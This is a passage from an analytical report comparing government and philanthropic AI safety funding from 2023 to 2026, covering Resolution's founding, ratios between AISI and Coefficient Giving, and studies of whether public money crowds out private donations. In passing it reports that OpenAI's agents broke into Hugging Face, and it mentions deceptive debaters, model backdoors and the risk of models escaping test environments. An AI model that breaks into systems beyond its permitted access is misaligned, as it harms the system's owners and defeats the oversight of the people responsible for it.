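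Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Two of Irving's colleagues on AISI's Alignment Team, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, joined him as founders, and Resolution expected more of the team to follow. The other four founders, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn.

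Holness-Tofts has moved between government and the effective altruism movement several times. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, he co-wrote the original introductory course on effective altruism and built a recruitment service at 80,000 Hours before leading strategy and operations for AISI's Alignment Project.

Several of the people who ran AISI's largest grant programme left, which may partly explain why AISI did not expect to run a similar programme in 2026. Resolution admitted that its hiring could worsen a shortage of experienced researchers across the field.

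### What Resolution plans to do

AI companies mostly test alignment methods on today's models and fix the problems they find. Resolution wants stronger reasons to believe a method will keep working when models become much more capable than people. It will combine mathematical theory with experiments and plans to use AI systems to speed up both.

One area is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. In a method called debate, two systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope the honest side will usually win, because it can point out flaws in a false argument.

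Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments in which Beth Barnes, then a colleague at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater might suspect an error but could not show the judge where it was. Two very capable AI systems could have the same difficulty, and researchers still lack a good solution.

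Resolution hopes to prove, under simplified assumptions, that with some oversight methods the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. Such results exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution does not expect to prove them for real networks, so it also plans experiments to bring actual training closer to the conditions in the proofs.

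Timaeus's theory may show when during training a small intervention would most affect a model's behaviour, but oversight methods are needed to work out which behaviour to encourage. Resolution gives this as a reason to put both groups in one organisation, since separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months might have only a few chances to do so before superintelligent AI arrived.

Irving has since hired a team for agent foundations, abstract research that had declined partly because donors lost interest. Its members are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that most safety research, including the team's own, probably won't help much if superintelligence arrives soon. Gillen considers slowing AI development a higher priority.

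Resolution admits that all of its approaches could fail. It isn't confident that automated research will work in time, because AI systems make mistakes that even experts find hard to catch. It chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that it could warn the public more freely if it found only obstacles. To some extent, this is also a reason to stay outside government, because a government chief scientist cannot criticise official policy as loudly as the head of a nonprofit can.

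### $160 million and £120 million

Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with the founders. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July. That was about a month after the launch, so the talks probably began before Resolution was public.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. A small part of the base is for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first, and Resolution plans to look for other funders once its methods have shown some success.

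The $160 million is almost the same as the £120 million (about $161 million) that the Treasury added to AISI's funding that October, and more than four times the £27 million in the Alignment Project, which Irving's team had run with money from 16 backers. One private donor could give a group of former AISI staff far more for alignment research than they had been able to distribute from inside the government.

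The comparison overstates Resolution's size relative to AISI. With the increase, AISI can expect about $480 million over four years. Only $108 million (about £81 million) of Resolution's money is unconditional. But AISI has to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, model testing and advice to ministers, while Resolution can spend everything on alignment.

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028. If each employee cost $454,000 a year, as IFP assumed for the US center, a staff of 60 would cost about $27 million a year and the base grant would last four years. Resolution will probably spend it faster, because it offers salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay and automated research requires a lot of computing. At twice IFP's cost per employee, the grant would last two years. The founders originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million and were preparing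 to seek at least ten times as much if the early research went well.

### The dispute over NIST and RAND

The best-known objection to hiring donor-funded groups came in December 2023, when the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about NIST's plans to pay outside organisations for AI safety research. They complained that researchers in the field often cited one another and did not improve their work in response to criticism from outside experts. They also objected that NIST had published nothing about how it would choose recipients.

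Politico reported that the dispute was about a possible award to RAND, which had received $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions.

Public competition addresses only part of the complaint. Rethink Priorities' contract drew 18 bids, which is reassuring, and the EU also invited rival bids. The single bid from SaferAI is closer to what the committee feared, although DSIT may have been right that nobody else could do the work. But competition doesn't help much with the concern about quality if the bidders share the same assumptions and the reviewers come from the same circle. To address that concern, an agency needs judges from outside the field who can reject work that insiders admire.

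Another risk is that advisers to a public body benefit from its choices. Paul Christiano, for example, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board while the organisation he had co-founded, the Alignment Research Center, ran ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's partners. The Taskforce applied DSIT's normal rules on conflicts of interest to its appointments. Those rules can keep an adviser out of a particular decision but do little about a shared view of which risks deserve attention.

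Hogarth's main argument for using such groups was that AI companies would be "marking their own homework" unless somebody else tested their models. In 2023 the government had almost no staff who could do this, and nonprofits funded by donors were among the few alternatives. METR refuses company money, which makes it more independent of the firms it assesses than a consultancy that sells them services. The donors have strong views about AI too, but a contract lets the government set the questions. The EU's tender, for instance, included lots covering manipulation and wider social risks, which many effective altruists rank below loss of control.

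Government work can also limit what a nonprofit may publish. Epoch AI insists on editorial control over anything it releases. It prefers to make its work public, but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. It tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. If other nonprofits charge governments less than the work costs, donors pay the difference.

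## Putting public and private figures on the same basis

Coefficient Giving committed about four times AISI's budget in 2025, and in 2026 it expects to commit more than 12 times AISI's original budget for that year. The 2026 ratio falls to about 5 after including the October 2026 increase in AISI's funding and counting grants when grantees receive the money. Private donors together still committed more in both years than governments allocated to named AI safety programmes. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are too uncertain to show which side committed more, and governments may spend more than donors on testing AI models.

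### The main ratios

DSIT (2025) first allocated AISI £66 million for 2025-26, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, 4.0 times as much. For 2026, AISI's planned £60 million is about $80 million, and Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion, at least 12.5 times as much.

AISI's allocation covers one year of spending, but Coefficient Giving's total includes money that some grantees will not receive until 2027 or 2028. The table shows how the ratios change under other assumptions.

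| Assumption | Ratio for 2025 | Ratio for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Calendar years for both | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| Pound worth $1.20 | 4.4 | 13.9 |
| Pound worth $1.45 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| AISI spends 17% less than its budget | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| Extra £120m spread over four years from 2026-27 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| Extra £120m spread over three years from 2026-27 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Grants paid evenly over two years | 3.0 | 8.5 |
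| Grants paid evenly over three years | 2.1–2.6 | 6.3 |
| Extra £120m over three years and grants paid over two | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Only grants from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team | 1.8 | No figure |

### Commitments and payments

Counting multi-year grants in full when they are committed makes a fast-growing funder look larger than counting its yearly payments would. Coefficient Giving recently committed more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years, $68 million to Epoch AI over three years, and $160 million to Resolution over an unpublished period. If Resolution's grant also covers three years and all three grants are paid in equal yearly amounts, the groups will receive about $111 million of the combined $298 million in the first year. Removing the other $187 million from the 2026 total would lower the ratio from 12.5 to about 10.

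That adjustment is incomplete, because Coefficient Giving also pays out older grants in 2026. A simple way to allow for both is to assume it pays half of each grant in the year of approval and half in the next. Its payments would then be about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. Spreading every grant over three years lowers the 2026 figure to about $506 million.

Payments would quickly catch up with commitments if commitments stopped growing. If Coefficient Giving committed another $1 billion in 2027, the two-year method would put its payments that year at $1 billion. Much of the gap with AISI would therefore only be delayed by a year.

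The public figures need a similar correction, because AISI could have spent less than its budget. ARIA spent about 17% less than Parliament had authorised in 2025-26. If AISI had underspent its first allocation by the same percentage, it would have spent about $73 million and the 2025 ratio would rise to 4.8. DSIT later raised AISI's budget for the year to £69 million, which on its own lowers the ratio to 3.8.

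### Years and exchange rates

AISI's financial year runs from April to March, the US center's from October to September, and Coefficient Giving reports by calendar year. Converting AISI's budget to calendar years means taking a quarter of one budget and three quarters of the next. The conversion makes little difference because AISI's budget changes slowly. The 2025 figure assumes that AISI had £50 million in 2024-25, half of the Taskforce's original £100 million.

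The choice of year can matter much more for donors. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, so moving the end of its reporting year from December to July would shift more than a third of the expected 2026 total into the following year. Averaging two or three years of grants is safer than relying on one.

Exchange rates have a modest effect too. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) used a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. Using that rate here would change AISI's 2026 budget in dollars by less than $1 million. A pound worth $1.20 or $1.45 would leave the 2026 ratio between 11 and 14. Applying one rate to every year also prevents a rise in the pound from looking like a rise in AISI's budget.

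### Announcements that cover several years

Treating a multi-year public announcement as one year's funding can erase the gap. Civil Service World reported £240 million for AISI in June 2025. That is about $319 million, or 91% of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, but DSIT spread the money over four years. Adding the £120 million from October 2026 brings AISI's total to about $479 million, which would seem to put it well ahead of Coefficient Giving's for 2025.

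HM Treasury did not say over what period AISI will receive the extra £120 million. If it arrives in three equal annual payments starting in 2026-27, AISI's budget for that year will be £100 million ($133 million) and the ratio will fall to 7.5. If all of it arrives in 2026-27, the ratio will fall to 4.2. If the first payment arrives in April 2027, the ratio for 2026 will remain 12.5.

The Treasury made the announcement almost seven months into the 2026-27 financial year. AISI would struggle to hire people and spend another £40 million before April, so 7.5 is probably a better guide to the years after 2026 than to 2026 itself.

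### Running costs, credits and double counting

AISI's budget covers its own staff and offices, but Coefficient Giving's grant totals leave out the cost of choosing grants. Manifund estimates that 75 people at Coefficient Giving work on AI, including a share of the support staff. At $350,000 each, the figure IFP used for salary, benefits and running costs at the US center, they would cost about $26 million a year. Adding that cost would raise the 2026 ratio only from 12.5 to 12.9.

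A comparison between AISI and a foundation should generally include AISI's running costs, because the foundation's grantees also spend their money on salaries, rent and computing. Those costs should be subtracted only when the question is how much money reaches researchers elsewhere.

In-kind support can distort the comparison more seriously. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertised up to £300 million for Britain's new laboratory, but Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that two-thirds of that is credits and model access. Counting the full £300 million as one year's public spending would give $399 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

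The totals below therefore leave out donated computing, including NVIDIA's promise to British researchers, which would add $50 million a year to private giving.

Counting money twice when one donor passes it to another is a smaller problem. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's money may pay for all of BlueDot Impact's expected $11 million in grants. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons and $0.9 million into its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) gave $2.8 million through Manifund's platform by November. These overlaps total about $17 million, around 1% of the highest estimate for private giving that year. Manifund also thinks that overlaps in its list do not substantially change the overall picture, though it could not trace every transfer.

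Money in joint programmes can be counted as both public and private. The public totals below therefore exclude Open Philanthropy's share of NSF's safety programme and the OpenAI money that the UK government counted in the Alignment Project's £27 million.

### How widely to define AI safety

A broad definition of AI safety funding can change the comparison more than any accounting rule. Reuters valued Britain's October package at around £600 million, mostly for defence against AI-related threats to health and security. AISI's £120 million was about a fifth of that total. Reuters also listed £60 million to invest in companies working on robotics and manufacturing, £18 million for a chip design academy and £15 million for a prize to solve public policy problems.

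Smaller choices, such as whether to count the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, can matter in individual years. The summit cost DSIT £27.7 million, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request. If half of the Taskforce's £100 million belonged to 2023-24, adding the summit would raise the British figure for that year by 55%. The summit may have influenced policy, but most of the money probably did not pay for research or testing.

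Security research is harder to classify. Sims reported that Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research would start with £8.22 million (about $11 million) of government money, slightly more than Congress gives the US center in a year. The laboratory aims to improve Britain's cyber resilience, which many AI safety donors would consider related to their work but separate from it. AISI is one of the laboratory's partners, so if AISI contributes any of the money, that part could also appear in AISI's budget.

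Funding for general AI research could be far larger than all of these sums. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Clark (2024) put UKRI's allocations to AI research at more than £1 billion, including doctoral training, the Alan Turing Institute and programmes on responsible AI. If a tenth of the £1 billion counted as safety research, that would be $133 million, more than AISI's budget for 2025-26. However, Clark did not say what period the £1 billion covers, so it cannot be converted into a yearly figure.

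A definition of AI safety funding that includes Britain's spending on biological threats should also include philanthropic biosecurity grants. Coefficient Giving committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Counting the British spending but not these grants would overstate government's share of funding.

### Public and private money from 2023 to 2026

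The table below uses the narrower approach, counting only AI safety institutes and research programmes created for AI safety. It covers cash only, in millions of dollars. Public figures are budgets for the financial year starting in each calendar year, except American figures, which use the US fiscal year. Multi-year public sums are spread evenly where possible. Private figures are commitments or reported donations in the calendar year.

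| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 67 | 67 | 88–92 | 80–133 |
| The US center | No figure | 10 | 10–15 | 10–15 |
| Other national institutes and the EU tender | 0 | 8–15 | 8–15 | 8–23 |
| Public research programmes | 3–8 | 14–18 | 22–25 | 22–55 |
| Public total | 70–75 | 99–110 | 128–147 | 120–226 |
| Effective-altruism-linked donors | 84–206 | 92–244 | 289–541 | 659–1,432 |
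| Other private donors | 0–7 | 0–12 | 25–67 | 25–420 |
| Private total | 84–213 | 92–256 | 314–608 | 684–1,852 |

AISI's first two figures divide the Taskforce's £100 million equally between 2023-24 and 2024-25, but the real split could be very different. The US center's higher figures include $5 million a year from its federal loan.

The lower figures for other institutes cover only Canada and India. The higher ones add Singapore's S$50 million, assuming it lasts five years. For 2026 they also include Australia's institute, on the same assumption, and a third of the EU's €9 million tender. Neither set includes Japan, South Korea, France or the European AI Office's own staff.

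The public research programmes are ARIA's Safeguarded AI, NSF's safety programme and, in 2026, AI Forge. The NSF range depends on whether one counts awards when NSF makes them or spreads the money over five years. The AI Forge range runs from no awards to 20 awards of $1.5 million. The ARIA figures spread the programme's £59 million evenly from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

Most of the uncertainty about private giving comes from Coefficient Giving. For 2024 and 2025, the lower figures count only giving by its technical safety team, and the higher figures use the largest published total. Coefficient Giving's own series starts in 2024, so the 2023 column reuses the 2024 range of $46 million to $168 million. McAleese's estimate of $73 million for 2022 falls within that range.

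Manifund provides figures for several other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024, while the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million in each year. Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 total, so it must have directed less than about $30 million in 2024. The table includes that amount only in the higher 2024 figure.

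The early figures for other private donors are especially weak. Manifund estimates in its database that AISTOF has given $47 million since 2023, including $40 million in 2025 and 2026. The other $7 million could belong to 2023 or 2024. The higher 2024 figure adds $5 million from the AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund. The 2025 range depends on whether one includes the Future of Life Institute, the joint fund and up to $30 million from Astralis.

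For 2026, the lower private total counts about $527 million of identifiable grants from Coefficient Giving and assumes every other group gives what it gave in 2025. The higher total assumes all donors meet their plans or Manifund's estimates, including a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. The true total is probably well inside this range, since some donors will fall short of their plans and some grants remain unpublished.

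Private donors appear ahead in 2023, but if all £100 million of the Taskforce's money belonged to 2023-24, the public total would rise to about $140 million and could exceed private giving. The ranges for 2024 overlap, so either side could have been ahead. *A genealogy of AI safety* could therefore be right that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If so, donors had regained the lead by 2025, when they gave between 2.1 and 4.8 times as much as governments. In 2026 the ratio is between 3 and 15.

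The missing institutes probably do not change the result for 2025. Governments would need another $167 million to match even the lowest private estimate. The European AI Office's planned 140 staff would cost about $64 million at the $454,000 per person that IFP's plan implies for the US center. Institutes in Japan, South Korea, France and elsewhere would then have to cost more than $100 million between them, which is more than AISI costs. That seems unlikely given the small budgets other governments have announced.

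### Grants to outside researchers

The gap is larger for researchers looking for outside funding, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) spends most of its budget on its own work. Its website lists more than £15 million in grant funding, but that figure matches the Alignment Project's total at launch, which included money from other backers. AISI's own grants probably cost between £9 million and £30 million over 2025-26 and 2026-27 combined, or about $6 million to $20 million a year.

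ARIA's Safeguarded AI adds about $22 million a year, and NSF adds up to $3 million. Public grants therefore came to roughly $28 million to $45 million in 2025. The US center has too little money for a large grant programme, and this total may leave out grants from other governments.

Coefficient Giving's $351 million was about 8 to 13 times the public total. But some of that money paid for training and career changes, which AISI's and ARIA's programmes largely leave out. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone accounted for $157 million, still at least 3.5 times the public total. Even if all the costs of AISI's known research contracts fell in one year, adding them would raise the public total by about $18 million and lower the ratio to about 2.5.

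The average grant from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team in 2025 was about three times the maximum in AISI's Challenge Fund. A single large grant for a project that needs several experienced researchers and a lot of computing power would therefore be easier to get from a donor, although the Alignment Project offers up to £1 million.

AI Forge could narrow the gap. If it made twenty awards at its limit, public grants in 2026 would reach about $75 million, but Coefficient Giving's identifiable grants that year would still be seven times as large. American universities would lead all of the AI Forge projects.

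### Testing and evaluation

Governments look much stronger in evaluation. Testing is a large part of AISI's work, though DSIT has not published how much of the budget goes to it. If testing takes between a third and three quarters of the original £60 million for 2026-27, AISI will spend about $27 million to $60 million on it. The US center could spend another $10 million to $15 million, since testing and standards are its main work. Together they would spend $37 million to $75 million.

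Private spending on evaluation is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's three-year grant from Coefficient Giving averages about $23 million a year, but Epoch spends part of its income on economics and other research. METR and Apollo Research do more work like AISI's, but their public accounts of funding don't include a comparable yearly budget. If Epoch's full $23 million counted as evaluation, METR, Apollo and other nonprofits would need to spend another $14 million to $52 million a year to match the two government institutes.

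Nonprofits could plausibly reach the lower figure, so it is unclear which sector spends more. But there is no sign that private spending is far ahead, as it is in grants. Public money also pays for some of the nonprofits' testing. The EU's contract with FAR.AI and AISI's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities count as public spending, even though donors helped build the organisations doing the work.

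Both estimates leave out testing by AI companies and the value of access to unreleased models.

### Which conclusions survive every method

Coefficient Giving spends more than AISI in 2026 by every reasonable method of counting a single year, even when the assumptions that most favour AISI are combined. If in 2026 it made only the $527 million of grants that outsiders can identify, and it pays every grant over three years, its payments that year would be about $349 million. That is 2.6 times AISI's budget of $133 million, which includes a third of the October increase, and about 1.5 times AISI's budget if the whole £120 million increase arrived that year.

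Coefficient Giving's lead over AISI in 2025 is less secure. Counting only its technical safety team and spreading that team's grants over two years gives about $102 million, against AISI's final budget of $92 million. If the team pays its grants over three years and committed as much in 2023 as in 2024, AISI is slightly ahead. Comparing one team with the whole of AISI understates Coefficient Giving's overall funding, but it shows that the usual four-to-one ratio depends on including security and fieldbuilding.

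The gap probably widened between 2025 and 2026, but this also depends on the method. If only the $527 million of identifiable grants is counted and AISI is credited with an extra £40 million, the ratio is about four in both years. The gap would widen much more if Coefficient Giving met its target of over $1 billion, even if the grants were spread over two or three years.

Private donors gave more than governments to AI safety as a whole in 2025 and 2026 under every version of the narrow definition tested here, but a broad definition can reverse this. For example, adding the whole £415 million British security package to 2026 could raise that year's public total to about $725 million, above the lowest private estimate of $684 million. Spreading the package over three years would bring the public total to only about $357 million, though adding a large share of UKRI's general AI research could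 put governments ahead again.

If general AI research is excluded, it is more certain that donors outspend government institutes on grants to outside researchers than that they outspend them in total. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone provided more funding than AISI's research contracts did. Evaluation is the only area where the available budgets don't show which side spends more. A breakdown of AISI's spending by type of work would improve the estimate most.

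## Whether public money replaces private money or pays for different work

Governments and donors mostly pay for different AI safety work. Governments pay for work with classified information and for technical standards, while donors pay for training, campaigning, and criticism of governments and companies. Both fund evaluation and alignment research, where public money could replace private money. Economists have found that a government grant to a charity often reduces the charity's private income, in some studies by three-quarters of the grant or more. There is little sign of this in AI safety so far, but nobody has tested it properly.

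Donors also pay to make governments better at handling AI, through fellowships in public offices and lobbying for bigger public budgets. Critics see this as a way for a few rich people to steer policy.

### Who pays for what

The table gives the main payer for each type of work, leaving out the AI companies' own teams.

| Type of work | Main payer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models | Probably governments | METR and other donor-funded groups also get access |
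| Work with classified information | Governments | Very little |
| Technical standards | Governments | Nonprofits can comment on drafts |
| Alignment theory | Donors | AISI's Alignment Project |
| Interpretability | Both | AI Forge and the Alignment Project support it, as do donors |
| Training and career changes | Donors | Public research grants pay for some doctoral students |
| Policy advocacy | Donors | Almost none |
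| Criticism of governments and companies | Donors | Public institutes can publish critical test results |

Access to an unreleased model depends on the company that built it, so a government institute has no automatic advantage over a nonprofit. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI turned to Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped start and still funds, according to Semafor. Redwood's chief scientist then helped investigate the incident independently. Parts of the US government had less access to important models. IFP reports that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

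Governments may gain an advantage in access to models as those models become more dangerous. Resolution expects companies to hold back some of their best models for long periods, and perhaps to share them only with outsiders who have strong security. Governments may also help decide who gets access, and they would probably favour their own institutes. Resolution gave the cost of security as one reason to start a single large organisation instead of several small ones.

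Classified work is the clearest case for public money. IFP wants the US center to combine secret intelligence with public information to study how other countries use AI. It also wants the government to check AI systems already running on its classified networks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Donors can't grant security clearances to the researchers they fund. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon also requires experts and facilities that belong to agencies such as the Department of Energy.

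IFP thinks the government can leave some of the work to others. It expects outsiders to do much of the research on finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It would also assign few of the center's staff to measuring models' general abilities because companies already do this well.

In standards work, the government's main advantage is its official role. A nonprofit could write an excellent guide to securing an AI data center, but NIST can develop one with the agencies that will use it and represent the United States in international standards bodies. Companies may also accept a standard more readily from an agency that isn't selling a product or running a campaign.

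Donors have more freedom over pay than the government does. The main federal scale is capped at $195,200 in Washington, although NIST can exceed it for some senior scientists. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises SFF's grant rounds, has advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, according to Manifund. Resolution pays high salaries but won't match the equity that AI companies give their staff. The government can still attract people who want access or a public role, but a donor can more easily outbid it for a particular researcher.

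Training also suits donors because public research councils pay for doctorates but would seldom pay for a coworking space or for career advice to someone thinking of leaving a job. Coefficient Giving invites applications for both and says it will decide within three months.

### Politics and criticism

Donors can also pay for work that would be politically awkward for a public institute. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, off-switches, liability laws and committees that could veto AI projects. A government could adopt any of these policies, but its research institute could hardly fund a campaign for them while ministers were undecided. AISI does not allow its grants to be used for lobbying.

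Tallinn has also offered at least $5 million towards a prize for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Independent supervisors would oversee the inspections, which would look for security problems before a model's release, such as ways it could escape its test environment. Inspection is usually a regulator's job, so here a donor is trying to start work that governments might later take over.

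Private funders also set political limits. After complaints about its 2026 grant round, Survival and Flourishing Corp said it didn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. SFF withdrew one recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. It also asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. One of them, FAR.AI, was itself an SFF grantee, so a critic of established safety groups might not consider the panel entirely neutral. Still, a critic who loses one donor can approach another, while most countries have only one national institute.

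### The overlap in evaluation

In autumn 2024, an outside analyst sorted Open Philanthropy's published technical AI safety grants by type. The grants listed for that year totaled $28 million, and about $19 million (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are also the main work of AISI and the US center. On this evidence, the largest private funder was spending most of its technical money on the same type of work as governments.

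The analyst classified most grants from their names alone, so some are probably in the wrong category. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the $28 million was an underestimate, because the year had two months left and some approved grants were not yet on the website. Open Philanthropy later put its technical safety team's total for 2024 at $46 million. If the two figures cover the same kinds of grants, the share for evaluations could be anywhere from 41% to 80%, depending on what the extra $18 million paid for.

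The high share was partly temporary, because most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The count also left out much of Open Philanthropy's spending on training, which a separate team handled, so evaluations were a much smaller part of its total AI safety giving.

The analyst worried that most of this work would only measure the danger. Good tests might show exactly when a dangerous system had arrived without stopping anyone from building it. The grantmaker answered that evidence of what models can do, and how fast they are improving, could persuade people to accept safeguards that take time and money. This is also the best argument for AISI's testing, but in both cases someone has to act on the results.

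Publicly and privately funded evaluators can do different work within the same category. A donor might pay a university to write a benchmark that anyone can run, while AISI tests whether an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks. These projects support each other, since AISI can use the benchmark and the university can use AISI's free software. If the donor and AISI both pay for similar tests of the same model, the second test is worth less, though it can still catch mistakes in the first.

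In alignment research, by contrast, governments have moved into a subject that donors had supported for years. Transformer noted that the Alignment Project opened a week after the White House also called for such funding. But private grants can be much smaller. The Corrigibility Research Fund, run by the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. In its first round it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500. Most Alignment Project grants start at £50,000, so an unknown researcher with a small project would still have to look to private donors.

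### How public money can reduce giving

The basic theory of crowding out assumes that donors care only about how much a nonprofit can spend. Suppose a donor wants a nonprofit to have $10 million a year and gives it the whole amount. If the government then taxes the donor $1 million and grants that money to the nonprofit, the donor can give $9 million instead. The nonprofit still has $10 million and the donor has still paid $10 million in total, so the grant has had no effect.

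Real donors also give for the pleasure of giving, which economists call "warm glow", and to look generous (Andreoni, 2019, *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*). Paying a tax satisfies neither motive, so donors should cut their gifts by less than the government spends. A grant could even attract donors who take it as a sign that the charity is good.

The effect of government grants on private donations is hard to measure because the same events can increase both. After a hurricane, for example, the Red Cross receives more from the government and from the public, which could make it appear that grants cause donations. In Abigail Payne's 1998 study of American charities, a simple comparison suggested that grants did not reduce donations. Payne then used only the changes in grants that she could predict from government payments to individuals in each state,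 which should have little to do with any one charity's popularity. With this method, she found that charities lost about 50 cents in donations for every dollar of grants.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used a similar method on tax returns from 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002. The charities provided services such as housing and food aid. Each extra $1,000 in government grants reduced donations by $727, almost entirely because the charities did less fundraising:

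| Effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change in the charity's money |
|---|---|
| The grant itself | +$1,000 |
| Donors' direct response | +$45 |
| Donations lost through reduced fundraising | −$772 |
| Fundraising costs saved | +$137 |
| Net gain | +$410 |

Fundraising brought in more than $5 for every dollar spent, so cutting it was expensive. Andreoni and Payne suggest that managers see fundraising as a necessary evil and would rather spend their time on the charity's main work. Donors also tend to distrust charities with high fundraising costs. In their preferred estimate, Andreoni and Payne find that the charities would have kept all their donations if they had continued to raise money as before. When other sets of charities were included, reduced fundraising still explained at least 70% of the lost donations.

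In their earlier study of 233 arts organisations and 534 social services organisations, arts groups also cut fundraising spending, by $265 for each $1,000 of grants, and social services groups cut it by $54.

The size of the loss also depends on who the donors are. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities and found they lost private income worth between 83% and 98% of a government grant. Individuals who gave directly would have given more if fundraising had stayed the same, but foundations and other charities gave less, which accounted for about a third of the total loss. Andreoni and Payne's explanation is that individuals treat a grant as a sign of quality, while foundations already know the charity well and feel their own money matters less once it has the grant.

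A British study co-written by Sarah Smith found the opposite effect. It covered more than 5,000 applications made between 2002 and 2005 for National Lottery grants of over £60,000. The researchers compared changes in income at charities that won and charities that lost, including some with similar scores. Winning increased a charity's total income and appeared to attract other money as well. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million and lasted beyond the year of the grant. Many applicants wanted money for a distinct new activity, which may explain why other funders also contributed.

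### Whether it has happened in AI safety

The Canadian result about foundations is the closest match to AI safety, because a few well-informed grantmakers supply most of the field's private money. If AISI paid for the best projects in alignment theory, the remaining projects there would look less attractive to Coefficient Giving, which could fund another kind of AI safety work instead. Private funding for alignment theory could therefore fall without reducing total private giving to the field.

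A charity that gets a government grant may do less fundraising and so lose private donations, as a food bank would if it stopped sending letters. This effect is probably weaker in AI safety because Coefficient Giving finds most of its AI grants through its own research. A nonprofit with a new government grant might still ask its current funder for a smaller renewal or put off looking for another donor.

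Andreoni and Payne also counted only grants, not government payments to charities for services under contract. FAR.AI's work for the European Commission, for example, would not have counted as a grant. A contract seems less likely to drive donors away, since the nonprofit has to spend the money on the service it sold. Most of AISI's budget pays for its own staff and other costs, which these studies don't cover. This spending could reduce private giving only if donors decided that AISI was already doing the work they would have paid for.

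Public funding could have crowded out some private funding even though both have grown since 2023. Suppose Coefficient Giving would have committed $400 million to AI safety in 2025 if AISI had never existed. It actually committed $351 million, so AISI would have crowded out $49 million, more than half of its own budget of about $92 million. Coefficient Giving's total would still have doubled in a year. Rapid progress in AI may have led both governments and donors to give more at the same time.

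The pattern of grants is slightly more informative than the totals. According to the 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's database, its technical grants for everything except evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022. Over the same period, governments set up institutes that mainly did evaluations. If those institutes had driven private money away, grants for evaluations should have fallen most, but evaluations became the largest category. Donors and governments apparently became interested in evaluations at the same time. This is weak evidence against crowding out, because the data were incomplete and one call for proposals explains much of the increase in evaluation grants.

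OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project suggests crowding in, where public money attracts private money. AISI already had a process for choosing projects, so OpenAI did not have to build its own. As in the lottery study, a funder that knew less about the individual researchers may have treated public backing as a sign of quality.

The Alignment Project would also allow a better test. Forty-one shortlisted proposals won no grant. Researchers could compare how much those teams and the winners received from donors before and after the decision, using AISI's scores to match teams of similar quality. If the unsuccessful teams later gained much more private money than the winners, that would suggest that public grants had replaced private ones. If the winners gained more, the grants had probably attracted donors. The sample is small. Universities also seldom publish the funding of individual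 projects, so AISI and the main donors would have to share their records.

### Fellowships in government

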